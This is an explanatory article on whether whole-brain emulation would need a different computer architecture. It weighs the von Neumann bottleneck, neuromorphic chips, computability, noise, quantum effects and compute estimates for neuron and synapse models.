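# Whether whole-brain emulation would require a different computer architecture than conventional hardware

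## What emulation is and why people think it needs new hardware

Whole-brain emulation is a proposal to scan one particular brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves as that brain would have. People often call an emulation of a person's brain an upload. Nobody has emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found meaningful progress only in small animals such as the fruit fly and the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

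An emulation needs a scan of the brain, a method for turning the scan into a model, and a computer that can run the model. Some people think present computers are so poorly suited to the way brains compute that engineers will have to design a different kind of machine to run the model.

### Emulation, simulation and brain-inspired AI

The term "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another's software by reproducing the other machine's low-level operations. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) applied the idea to brains and defined it formally. Suppose that a brain's state x at one moment, together with its inputs I, determines its state at the next moment, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and that its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A model simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it produces the same outputs to within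 some tolerance. It emulates the brain if its internal steps also match, meaning that its update rule is the same f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

This standard is too demanding if taken strictly. A network of only three neurons can be chaotic, which means that two copies that start out slightly different will come to behave differently. But brains are noisy, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, on which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then does something that the original might well have done. This makes the computer easier to build, because it does not have to predict one brain's exact future.

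Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. They count a model as whole-brain only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

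Neuroscientists use "brain simulation" more loosely, for any computer model of neural tissue, including models that are wired at random from statistics and copy no individual brain. Such models are not emulations, but they are still good evidence about hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom saw no difference in storage between a randomly wired model and a scanned one of the same structure, provided the random model keeps its connections in memory instead of regenerating them when needed.

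Brain-inspired AI is further from emulation. The artificial neural networks behind today's language models consist of units that loosely resemble neurons, but their connections aren't copied from a brain. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good. Running these networks mostly involves multiplying large, regular tables of numbers, while a model of a brain has to handle scattered, irregular signals, so a chip that excels at AI may be mediocre at emulation.

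### What a brain does

A neuron receives signals mostly through branching fibres called dendrites and sends them out through another fibre called the axon. Incoming signals raise or lower the voltage across the cell's membrane. If the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires a spike, a pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second that travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other neurons. At most synapses, the spike releases a chemical that slightly changes the receiving neuron's voltage, by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. These strengths change with experience, and neuroscientists generally think that much of memory is stored in them. A synaptic event is the delivery of one spike across one synapse.

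A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses or more, which is over a thousand synapses per neuron on average. Sandberg and Bostrom use round figures of 100 billion neurons and 1,000 trillion connections, and their tenfold higher connection count makes any estimate of the computation required ten times larger. Neurons fire a few times a second or less on average. If each neuron fires once per second, 100 trillion synapses produce 100 trillion synaptic events per second. The brain does this on about 20 watts. Alipour's *Neuromorphic Hardware Designs*, a survey for the emulation group Carboncopies, contrasts this figure with the enormous power draw of supercomputers.

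Nobody knows how much of the biology a model must include, and each finer level of detail requires more computation. It might be enough to track spikes and synaptic strengths, or the model might also have to include the electrical state of each stretch of dendrite, or the chemistry inside the cell. Most participants in the workshop behind the 2008 roadmap expected the required level of detail to fall somewhere in that range.

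### The computer beside it

Almost every computer in use is a von Neumann machine, in which processors fetch both instructions and data from a separate memory, calculate, and write the results back. When a simulated neuron fires, such a machine looks up the list of a thousand or more neurons that receive its signal. For each of them, it fetches the strength of the synapse and the running total of the neuron's input, adds the two, and writes the new total to memory. In the simplest models, the arithmetic is one addition per synapse, and the rest of the work is moving data to and from memory.

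A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to many pieces of data at once, and a much wider path to its memory than an ordinary processor has. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom mentioned GPUs in a footnote, as cheap special hardware that might bring improvements of several orders of magnitude if emulation could be mapped onto it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 the field had shifted towards GPUs, and a single one could simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's. Like an ordinary processor, though, a GPU still keeps most of its data in memory outside the arithmetic units. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simplified mouse brain needs 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One current GPU can do the arithmetic fast enough but holds at most 288 gigabytes, so the model has to be spread over several GPUs, which must exchange spikes.

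The plainest difference between a brain and a von Neumann machine is the location of memory. A synapse's strength is a physical property of the synapse and acts on the signal where it is stored. A von Neumann machine keeps that strength as a number in a memory chip and has to move it to the processor every time it handles a spike at that synapse.

The brain also does far more in parallel. All 86 billion neurons operate at once. A large GPU has perhaps twenty thousand arithmetic units, so each unit would have to simulate more than four million neurons in turn.

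Neurons work on a scale of thousandths of a second, while a processor takes a billion or more steps each second. The processor can therefore take about a million steps in the time of one spike. Without this difference in speed, it would not be feasible for a processor to simulate neurons one after another.

Communication is harder to assess. A neuron sends little data, because its spikes are rare, all or nothing, and carry hardly any information beyond their source and timing. But each spike goes to a thousand or more destinations, some of them far across the brain. Computer networks work best when a few processors exchange large blocks of data, whereas a brain model sends a great many tiny messages almost everywhere. Sandberg and Bostrom thought high connectivity was the main problem in running simulations across many processors, although they noted that programmers had reduced the problem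 considerably by sending only the time and place of each spike.

### Where the worry comes from

John Backus, who led the creation of the programming language Fortran, gave the separation of memory and processor a bad reputation in his 1977 Turing Award lecture. He restated the point five years later in *Function-level computing* (Backus, 1982), which described a computer as a processor, a memory and a connection between them that carries one word of data at a time. The whole contents of the memory have to pass through that connection and back. Backus called the connection the "von Neumann bottleneck" and complained that it blocked parallel operation.

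His main target was software. He thought the bottleneck had shaped programming languages for the worse, and he wanted languages that combined whole programs instead of altering memory one word at a time. He also pointed to a different machine, designed by Gyula Mago of the University of North Carolina, with up to a million small cells arranged in a tree. The cells at the base both stored data and worked on it. *Random Remarks on "Can programming be liberated from the von Neumann style?"* (1978), a memo filed under the initials JMC, apparently those of the computer scientist John McCarthy, objected that parallelism solves the bottleneck and that programmers can have it in either style of language. GPUs have since supported part of that objection by running thousands of operations at once under fairly conventional programs, but memory access still slows them down.

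Carver Mead, a chip designer at the California Institute of Technology, connected the complaint to brains. In *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems* (1990), he estimated that the brain used energy about a billion times more efficiently than the digital technology of the day, and ten million times more efficiently than the best digital technology he could imagine. Even at that limit, a digital machine would need 10 megawatts to process information at the rate of one human brain.

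Mead then asked where the energy went. Switching a single transistor took little energy, and he expected it soon to come close to the nervous system's efficiency. A digital operation used about a million times as much energy as switching one transistor. Mead attributed a factor of 100 to wiring, since most of the energy went into charging the wires between transistors, and the remaining factor of 10,000 to the roughly 10,000 transistors that a digital chip switches to perform one operation.

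The two losses have different remedies. Designers can reduce the wiring loss by keeping data close to where the chip uses it. This works for both digital and analogue chips, and Mead reported digital chips built this way that cut power by a factor of 10 to 100. To avoid the other loss, designers would have to replace digital logic with analogue circuits that compute using the physics of the transistor. The current through a transistor rises exponentially with the controlling voltage over a wide range, much as the current through a nerve membrane does, so a few transistors can imitate a synapse. Mead called systems built on these principles "neuromorphic".

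Mead's billion-fold ratio describes 1990 and should not be applied to later hardware. He expected transistors to stop working at sizes much below a tenth of a micrometre, and manufacturers passed that point in the early 2000s. His observation about wires does not depend on the ratio. He also denied that there was "any magic in the nervous system" and held that circuits could emulate all of it once people understood how it worked.

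Sandberg and Bostrom made an even milder claim in their 2008 roadmap, writing that special-purpose hardware "may be found to be necessary or effective". They treated it as an alternative pathway that might run emulations more efficiently. They expected fairly ordinary progress in computers to be enough if modelling at the level of neurons and synapses suffices. They also saw the expense of developing dedicated chips as an obstacle unless somebody else wanted the chips too.

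### The argument and its ambiguities

Put together, the case for new hardware runs as follows.

1. The brain's architecture differs from that of a von Neumann machine.
2. The difference makes some of the brain's work hard for von Neumann machines.
3. An emulation must do that work, and do it at a useful speed.
4. Therefore new hardware must come before the first emulation.

Hardly anyone would dispute that the brain and conventional computers have different architectures. But work can be "hard" for a conventional computer because it wastes time and electricity, and a large enough one may still be able to do it. The conclusion that emulation needs a different architecture follows only if the work is so hard that no conventional machine anyone would build could do it. An emulation also may not have to work the way the brain does. It has to reproduce the same changes of state, but a programmer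 can, for example, collect all the spikes bound for one processor and send them as a single message, which no brain does.

"Require" is equally ambiguous. In the strongest sense, it means that conventional hardware cannot run a faithful emulation at all, even given centuries and unlimited memory. Backus's argument about the bottleneck and Mead's about energy don't support that claim, because both concern efficiency rather than what computers can compute.

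A more modest claim is that an emulation needs new hardware to run in real time. Researchers measure speed by the real-time factor, which is machine time divided by simulated brain time, so 1 is real time and smaller is faster. At a factor of 1,000, simulating one day of brain time takes about two years and nine months. Whether that is a "useful speed" depends on what the emulation is for. It could not hold a conversation or control a robot, but it could live in a virtual environment slowed to match, and a neuroscientist might learn a great deal from it.

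The word can also refer to cost. Alipour argues for neuromorphic chips on the grounds of speed, money and power, and one of his criteria is that a platform should be efficient enough for more than one brain in the world, "possibly for billions of them". That is a sensible criterion for a mature technology, but the first emulation needs far less. Large data centres already draw several times Mead's 10 megawatts, so using that much power would make an emulation expensive but would not prevent it.

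Finally, someone may accept that a conventional machine could reproduce everything a brain does, quickly and affordably, and still deny that the result would be conscious. Faster or cheaper chips would not resolve this objection. Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap has one criterion for an emulation whose activity is recognisably that of a particular brain and a separate one for an emulation with subjective experience, and it leaves the second largely unexamined.

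"New hardware" can also mean two very different things. One is a new chip that existing factories can make. Engineers routinely produce such chips when a calculation matters enough. Alipour cites GRAPE-6, a special-purpose computer for simulating gravity between galaxies that delivered its computing power at a sixteenth of the cost of a Blue Gene supercomputer. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a study of climate modelling in which customised versions of ordinary embedded processors cut costs 24- to 34-fold and power about a hundredfold. Mead's circuits had an unfamiliar design, but they belong here too because they used standard silicon and a method of storing charge that manufacturers had used since 1971.

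A different architecture can also mean a new physical basis for computing, such as light, quantum states or living tissue in place of silicon transistors. If any faithful emulation needs a new physical basis, nobody can say when the first one will run, or whether it will. If a new chip is needed only to make emulation cheap, developing it might add some years and a large bill, but a slower, more expensive emulation could run in the meantime.

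## Whether a conventional computer could reproduce a brain at any speed

The strongest claim is that no conventional computer could ever run a faithful emulation. The main argument against it comes from the theory of computation. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an idealised machine that follows a finite table of rules and reads and writes symbols one at a time on an endless tape. He showed that a single machine of this kind can imitate every other if its tape starts with a description of the machine to imitate. Conventional computers share this property, called universality, except that their memory is finite. Given enough memory, a conventional computer can carry out any procedure that any other digital computer can, however the other's chips are laid out.

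Because a brain is not a digital computer, the argument also depends on the physical Church-Turing thesis, which states that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical process can compute. Sandberg and Bostrom base their case for emulation on this thesis, which is an unproven conjecture about physics. They add that even if it is true, the computation may not be feasible.

### Doing parallel work in series

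A brain's neurons all work at once, but a single processor core, one of the calculating units on a chip, can simulate them one after another and get the same result. The program keeps two copies of the model's state, one for the present moment and one for the next. The core updates each neuron in turn, reading only from the present copy and writing only to the next one, so the order doesn't matter. After the last neuron, the new copy becomes the present one and the simulated clock moves on by one step. The model doesn't depend on how long the core took, so a slow machine and a fast one produce the same sequence of states.

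The cost is time, and there is a simple bound on it. Let W be the total number of operations, and D the length of the longest chain in which every operation needs the result of the one before. If p processors each do one operation per unit of time, they can finish in a time

T ≤ W/p + D.

We can see why by sorting the operations into D layers, so that each layer uses only results from earlier layers. The processors can do a layer of w operations in at most w/p + 1 rounds, where the extra round covers any remainder too small to occupy all of them. Adding up the rounds for all D layers gives the bound.

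If a human brain has 100 trillion (10^14) synaptic events per second, a core that handles a billion (10^9) per second and never waits for memory needs 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours, to simulate one second of brain time. This is 100,000 times slower than real time, so a simulated day takes about 270 years.

More cores shorten this almost in proportion, because the chain of dependent operations is short. If the model advances in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, each simulated second takes 10,000 steps. Within a step, a neuron's 1,000 inputs can be added in pairs, and the sums added in pairs again until one total remains, which takes ten rounds. If we allow 20 rounds per step in total, D is 200,000 operations, which a core does in a fifth of a millisecond. In theory, 100,000 cores could therefore run the model in almost exactly real time. Real machines are much slower because moving data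 takes most of their time.

### What the argument assumes about brains

Universality guarantees only that a computer can run a model of the brain, provided that the model is computable. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophical paper on neuromorphic chips, counts a system as simulating a target, relative to a model, if the system's measurable properties map onto the model's mathematical states. (This broad use of "simulate" includes what Sandberg and Bostrom call emulation.) The paper's example is a forest fire modelled as a grid, in which each cell holds a 0 for bare ground, a 1 for a tree or a 2 for a burning tree. A computer that updates the grid reproduces the pattern of the fire's spread but not its heat. Some philosophers think that consciousness is more like the heat than the pattern, in which case simulating a brain wouldn't produce it. If the model is right, though,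 the pattern is enough to reproduce the brain's behaviour.

It is an open question whether a correct model of the brain can leave out most of the physics. Sandberg and Bostrom assume "scale separation", meaning that at some level of detail the larger and slower processes stop depending on the particulars of the smaller and faster ones. Lasers have this property, so physicists can predict how a beam grows and decays without following each atom. Turbulent fluids lack it, and nobody can predict their large-scale motion without also simulating the small-scale motion. If brains resembled turbulence at every scale, a model built from neurons and synapses would fail on any computer, neuromorphic or conventional. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it a strictly empirical question which details are necessary, and their candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and the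 diffusion of signalling molecules. Including these would require more computation, but none of them looks uncomputable.

The remaining objections are more fundamental. They concern quantities that no finite number of digits can express, future behavior that no calculation can predict, and physical processes that an ordinary computer might be unable to simulate.

### Continuous quantities

A neuron's voltage varies smoothly, while a digital computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so simulating the voltage introduces tiny rounding errors. A well-known mathematical result seems to imply that even the smallest of these errors matters.

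*Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) studies networks with a fixed number of simple units. At each step, a unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and outputs the total, replacing totals below 0 with 0 and totals above 1 with 1. *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018) summarises how the power of such a network depends on its weights. If the weights are whole numbers, the network is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. If they are fractions, it is as powerful as a Turing machine. If they can be any real numbers, it can answer questions that no Turing machine can.

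Siegelmann and Sontag designed a network of roughly 1,000 units that stores an infinite series of circuits, one for each length of input, in the digits of a single weight. The network looks up the right circuit and runs it. If no program could generate those digits, the network can give answers that no program could, so its extra power comes entirely from information already in the weight. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023) turns this into a scale on which networks become more powerful as the digits of their weights become harder to compress into a short program. The scale also covers networks whose weights change over time, as synapses do.

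Siegelmann has suggested that this might apply to biology. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from her research group, argues that nobody has to write the real number in explicitly, because any process that a real number affects may be able to compute things that a Turing machine can't. Slight differences in the properties of individual neurons might be enough to have this effect.

The 1994 paper contains a good reason for doubt. Siegelmann and Sontag compare the weights to the stiffness and friction of a spring, and they grant that replacing such constants with fractions would give the same qualitative behaviour over any finite period. The exact values matter only in the long run. An error in their networks can grow by at most a fixed factor at each step, so the number of digits needed rises only in proportion to the number of steps, and an emulation that runs for a finite time needs finitely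 many digits.

Noise is an even bigger problem for the objection. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen let random noise disturb a network's state at every step, and required only that it answer correctly with a probability some fixed margin above one half. They proved that arbitrarily small amounts of noise reduce such a network to the power of a finite automaton, even if it has unlimited time and arbitrary real weights. The theorem requires the noise to meet a mild smoothness condition, and covers networks of noisy spiking neurons. Roughly, noise makes nearby states hard to tell apart, so the network can use only a finite number of distinct states, and digits too fine to distinguish through the noise carry no usable information.

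The loss is greater when the noise follows a bell curve. Maass and Sontag showed that a network with such noise cannot even recognise all strings that begin with 0, because the noise erases its memory of the first digit if the string is long enough. Limited precision has a similar effect even without noise. *Stronger Separation of Analog Neuron Hierarchy by Deterministic Context-Free Languages* (2021) notes that networks whose states have bounded precision are no more powerful than finite automata.

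A conventional computer has finite memory, which makes it a finite automaton, so a large enough one can do whatever a noisy analogue network can. However, the theorem covers networks that run in discrete time steps, which real neurons do not, and the equivalent automaton may have an astronomical number of states. The theorem therefore supports the claim that emulation is possible, but does not show that it would be easy.

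In practice, a simulation needs only a modest number of digits. Each additional bit halves the rounding error. A neuron's voltage ranges over about 100 millivolts, and Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in recordings of brain tissue at tens of microvolts. Fourteen bits divide that range into steps of about 6 microvolts, which is below the noise. The 32-bit format that most scientific software can use has 24 bits of precision, which gives steps of about 6 billionths of a volt over the same range. Slow learning can be a problem because each change to a synapse may be smaller than one rounding step and be rounded away, but the programmer can fix this by giving the synapse more bits.

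### Chaos and the brain's own noise

Adding bits delays the divergence caused by chaos but doesn't prevent it. In a chaotic system, a small initial error d grows roughly as d·e^(λt), where λ measures how quickly neighbouring paths separate. Halving the error therefore delays divergence by only a fixed amount of time. If errors grew tenfold every tenth of a second, seven more decimal digits would keep the model close to the original for another 0.7 seconds. The divergence can also affect behaviour. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions.

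Neither a computer nor a perfect biological copy could reproduce exactly what a particular brain would have done. Synapses release their chemicals unreliably, and some of the processes that alter synapses involve so few molecules that chance determines the outcome. A brain returned twice to exactly the same state would soon do different things each time. The softer standard for emulation therefore compares a model's errors with the brain's own noise.

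The standard needs one qualification, because consistent errors add up faster than random ones, which partly cancel. Suppose a model's error in some quantity is 1% of the noise at each step but always has the same sign. After n steps, the error has grown to 0.01n times the noise of a single step, while the noise has grown to about √n times. The error overtakes the noise after 10,000 steps, or one second at 0.1 milliseconds per step. A neuron's voltage is fairly safe from this because it keeps returning towards its resting value. But a synapse's strength can persist for much longer, so a slight bias in the learning rule could gradually turn the emulation into a different person. Better measurements and models would reduce that risk, but a different computer architecture would not. Analogue chips also add errors of their own, because no two of their circuits are quite alike.

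An emulation also has to include noise, because the brain may depend on it. In stochastic resonance, for example, random fluctuations help a sensory cell detect a signal that would otherwise be too weak. Computers usually generate "random" numbers with a fixed calculation. Sandberg and Bostrom expect these numbers to be good enough if the sequence takes long enough to repeat. If they are not, an attached device can supply random numbers from a quantum process. Neither method would work if the brain's apparent noise carried information, but Sandberg and Bostrom know of no evidence that it does.

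### Non-computable and quantum processes

Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that a clear example of the mind doing something non-computable would rule out emulation on any Turing machine. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose believes that mathematics provides one. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Penrose argues that mathematicians can nevertheless see that these statements are true, so their understanding cannot consist of following rules. The usual reply is that such a statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians, who make mistakes, have no guarantee that the rules behind their own thinking are consistent.

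If Penrose were right, a quantum computer wouldn't help, because it can compute only what a Turing machine can, although it does some calculations far faster. Emulating a brain would need a machine based on physics that nobody has yet worked out.

A more limited proposal is that neurons perform ordinary quantum computations. This would be the strongest case for new hardware. A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition, and a full description of n qubits generally takes 2^n numbers. Fifty qubits need about a thousand trillion numbers, and 300 need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Some quantum systems allow shortcuts, but nobody has found a general one or proved that none exists. A Turing machine with an endless tape could still do the calculation, but no conventional computer that anyone could build would have enough memory.

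Penrose and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that the quantum process takes place in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a brain contains about 10^16 of them. If each stored one qubit and all of them worked together, a conventional emulation would have to track 2 to the power of 10^16 numbers. Even if the quantum links stopped at the edge of each cell, every cell would amount to a quantum computer with 130,000 qubits. A quantum computer would be necessary for such an emulation but not sufficient, because no existing proposal for scanning a brain could capture its quantum state.

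But superpositions are fragile. A particle that bounces off a system carries away information about the system's position, which destroys the superposition. Physicists call this decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999), the physicist Max Tegmark calculated how long superpositions would last in a brain. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have those ions on both sides at once. Collisions with other ions and with water molecules would destroy this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. He calculated that superpositions of the electrical disturbances that might travel along microtubules would last 10^-13 seconds.

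Both times are far too short to matter. A spike takes about a thousandth of a second, and thought and speech take longer. The microtubule disturbance is faster, but it still takes about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short tube, millions of times longer than its superposition would last. The estimates are rough, but Tegmark leaned towards overstating how long superpositions survive, and his conclusion doesn't depend on fine details. Even a neuron that fired by moving a single ion would lose its superposition in about 10^-14 seconds.

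Tegmark also argued more generally that any well-isolated quantum system in the brain would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons. This is less persuasive as an argument against quantum computation, since a quantum computer also loses its superposition when somebody reads out the answer, and it needs isolation only while it calculates. Hameroff and others have replied along these lines, proposing mechanisms that might shield superpositions in the brain for significant periods.

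Another reply to Tegmark, also titled *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes*, defends a theory in which thoughts influence the brain through quantum effects. It accepts that decoherence destroys the effects that quantum computers use. The theory relies on a different effect, which decoherence leaves intact. If the theory is correct, an emulation might lack something important, but there would be no reason to think that a quantum computer could supply it.

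In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom found no direct evidence of quantum computation in neurons, and they knew of nothing the brain does that seemed to need a quantum explanation. They saw no sign of quantum effects beyond ordinary quantum chemistry, which determines how molecules behave but which a model can usually summarise in a few measured rates, such as how fast an ion channel opens. Zanichelli and colleagues' 2025 list of details that might prove necessary does not include quantum computation, although they don't claim that the list is complete. To establish that neurons use quantum computation, experimenters would have to find superpositions in living neurons that last long enough to compute with, and show that the results affect when neurons fire.

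### What universality leaves open

On this evidence, there is no good reason to think that a brain's behaviour is beyond a conventional computer with unlimited time and memory. But this conclusion holds however much time and memory the simulation needs, as long as both are finite. At the single core's pace of 28 hours per simulated second, a ten-second reply would take nearly twelve days, which might be bearable. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite an estimate that a brain whose microtubules did ordinary, non-quantum computing would perform 10^28 operations per second. The same core would need about 300 billion years to simulate one second of that brain, more than twenty times the age of the universe. Both calculations are possible in Turing's sense. Which is closer to what an emulation would involve depends on how much detail the model needs, and on how much arithmetic and memory that detail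 takes.

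## How much arithmetic and memory a simulated brain needs

Estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain in real time range from 10^15 to 10^43 floating-point operations per second. Most of this spread comes from uncertainty about how much biology the model has to include. A floating-point operation is a calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored to a limited number of digits. A single GPU of the kind AI companies were buying in 2024 can do about 10^15 of these per second at 16-bit precision.

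### Models of a neuron

The simplest widely used model that produces spikes is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It gives the whole cell a single voltage V, which rises with the incoming current I and leaks back towards a resting value:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

R is the membrane resistance, and the time constant τ sets how fast the voltage V leaks away. When V reaches a fixed threshold, the neuron fires and the program resets V to a lower value.

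A computer advances the equation in small steps. If the programmer combines the constants beforehand, a one-millisecond step replaces V with V + I + a − bV, which takes one multiplication and three additions or subtractions. *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?* (Izhikevich, 2004) therefore gives a figure of four operations per simulated millisecond, plus a comparison with the threshold.

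Izhikevich also checked eleven neuron models against 20 behaviours that real neurons show when an experimenter injects a simple current. A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron can fire steadily and add up its inputs, but it cannot fire in bursts, fire on release from inhibition, or change its threshold according to recent activity. He called it "one of the worst models to use in simulations". Even so, a model of the whole fruit-fly brain, built from such neurons and the fly's actual wiring, predicted how circuits for feeding and grooming respond. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), counts this result as real progress.

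Izhikevich's own model adds a second variable, u, which stands for the cell's slower recovery:

dV/dt = 0.04V² + 5V + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bV − u)

When V reaches 30 millivolts, the program resets it to c and adds d to u. Different values of a, b, c and d reproduce all 20 behaviours, using 13 operations per millisecond. But of the two variables, only V, the voltage, corresponds to anything in particular that an experimenter could measure in the membrane.

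The Hodgkin-Huxley model, published in 1952 and based on experiments with the giant axon of the squid, does describe the membrane. It calculates the currents that flow through sodium and potassium channels and through a leak:

C dV/dt = I − g_Na m³h(V − E_Na) − g_K n⁴(V − E_K) − g_L(V − E_L)

C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, each g is the maximum conductance of one type of channel, and each E is the voltage at which the current through that type of channel stops. The variables m, h and n, each with its own equation, lie between 0 and 1 and describe how far the channels' gates are open. Because the model traces the shape of every spike, Izhikevich used steps of 0.1 milliseconds, each taking 120 operations, or 1,200 operations per millisecond.

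By these figures, the Hodgkin-Huxley model needs almost a hundred times as much computation as Izhikevich's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models use different time steps. In *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, Skocik and Long worked out how small the steps had to be for each model to give accurate results. With those steps, the two needed about the same amount of computation, and leaky integrate-and-fire needed the least. This contradicts a common belief. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020), in *On the accuracy and computational cost of spiking neuron implementation*, say it has been widely accepted for over a decade that Izhikevich's model is as efficient as leaky integrate-and-fire. A model with measurable ion channels may therefore need little extra computation.

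All three models represent the neuron as a single point. In a real neuron, a stretch of dendrite can produce its own local spike, and two inputs that arrive close together on one branch can have a different effect from the same inputs on separate branches. To capture this, modellers divide the cell into compartments, give each a set of Hodgkin-Huxley equations, and let current flow between neighbours. The amount of computation grows roughly in proportion to the number of compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five may be enough in many situations, although some models have thousands.

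At the finest level, a program can follow the individual atoms of an ion channel. Such simulations usually cover less than a millionth of a second, while channels operate over milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to help indirectly, by supplying measurements for coarser models. Carlsmith (2020) reports in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that the neuroscientist Henry Markram estimated a real-time molecular simulation of the human brain would need about 4 × 10^29 operations per second. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is about 5 × 10^15 operations per neuron per simulated millisecond.

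| Neuron model | What it captures | Operations per neuron per simulated millisecond | All 86 billion neurons in real time, operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | Summing of inputs, firing at a fixed threshold | 4 to 40 | 3 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^15 |
| Izhikevich | Bursts, rebounds and other firing patterns | 13, rising to hundreds or thousands with small time steps | 10^15 or more |
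| Hodgkin-Huxley | Currents through ion channels | About 1,200 | 10^17 |
| Five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley | Some of the processing in dendrites | About 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Molecular | Behaviour of molecules | About 5 × 10^15 | 4 × 10^29 |

### Models of a synapse

Synapses outnumber neurons by more than a thousand to one, so the choice of synapse model can affect the required arithmetic and memory more than the choice of neuron model. The least demanding synapse model stores one fixed strength per synapse, which the program adds to the receiving neuron's input whenever a spike arrives.

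The effect of a real synapse rises and fades over several milliseconds. Modellers often describe this with an alpha function, in which the effect at time t after the spike is proportional to t·e^(−t/τ). If many synapses on a neuron share the same time course, the program can add their effects together and track the total as it fades, using only a few variables per neuron.

Synapses also change with use. In the Tsodyks-Markram model of short-term plasticity, a synapse has a limited stock of resources. Each spike uses up a fraction of the stock, and the stock recovers over a second or so. The fraction can also rise after a spike and then drift back. A rapid series of spikes can therefore weaken or strengthen a synapse. A simulation has to track both the stock and the fraction for each synapse, and perform perhaps ten or twenty operations each time a spike arrives.

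Learning requires long-term plasticity, changes in strength that last for hours, days or longer. A common rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. If the sender fires first, by an interval Δt, the change is

Δw = A·e^(−Δt/τ)

where A sets the size of the change and τ is some tens of milliseconds. A similar formula with a minus sign covers the reverse order. Each neuron can keep a fading record of its own recent spikes, so the rule adds few variables. However, a synapse now has to change when the receiving neuron fires as well as when the sending neuron does, which roughly doubles the number of updates. The simple rule also fails to predict what happens during bursts or at different firing rates. Better ones consider groups of three or more spikes, or track the calcium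 that enters the receiving cell, which adds at least one more variable per synapse.

The amount of arithmetic depends even more on how often the program updates a synapse than on the rule it applies. A time-driven simulation updates every element at every step. With 100 trillion (10^14) synapses and steps of 0.1 milliseconds, this requires 10^18 synapse updates per second of brain time. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If neurons fire once per second on average, this requires 10^14 updates, ten thousand times fewer. The program can skip the updates between spikes because it can work out in a single calculation how far a synapse has recovered since its last spike. Hodgkin-Huxley neurons are harder to simulate this way because their voltages and channels change continuously between spikes. The reduction in updates is also smaller when a network is very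 active.

### The range in the 2008 roadmap

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom roughly estimated the operations per second needed at different levels of detail by multiplying the number of elements in the model by the operations per update and the updates per second. The coarsest level with an estimate models populations of neurons rather than single cells and needs 10^15 operations per second. Zanichelli and colleagues give the top of the roadmap's range as 10^30, but the roadmap also includes a finer level, which models the random behaviour of single molecules and needs 10^43.

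Finer models have more elements, and those elements change faster, so each step to a finer scale increases two of the numbers being multiplied. The range therefore spans 15 orders of magnitude, or 28 if single molecules are included. By comparison, the number of synapses in a human brain is uncertain by about one order of magnitude.

Most participants in the roadmap's workshop thought the level of detail needed was likely between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18 operations per second, and a model that includes the cell's metabolism, at 10^25. Even this narrower range spans a factor of ten million. Carlsmith noticed that the estimate for a spiking network doesn't seem to follow from the roadmap's own method, since 10^15 synapses, each using ten operations per step at a thousand steps per second, would require 10^19. He also suspected strong selection effects in who attended the workshop.

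Experts who disagree about how much detail is necessary often differ on who has the burden of proof. Carlsmith found that some start with simple models that have had some success and ask for evidence that anything more is necessary, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for evidence that a simplification loses nothing important. Experiments can't yet settle the matter, partly because nobody can record the activity of all of a neuron's synapses at once. A wiring diagram does little to settle it either. Biologists have had one for the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but in 2020 there was still no model that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations. By 2025, simulations could reproduce some basic behaviours.

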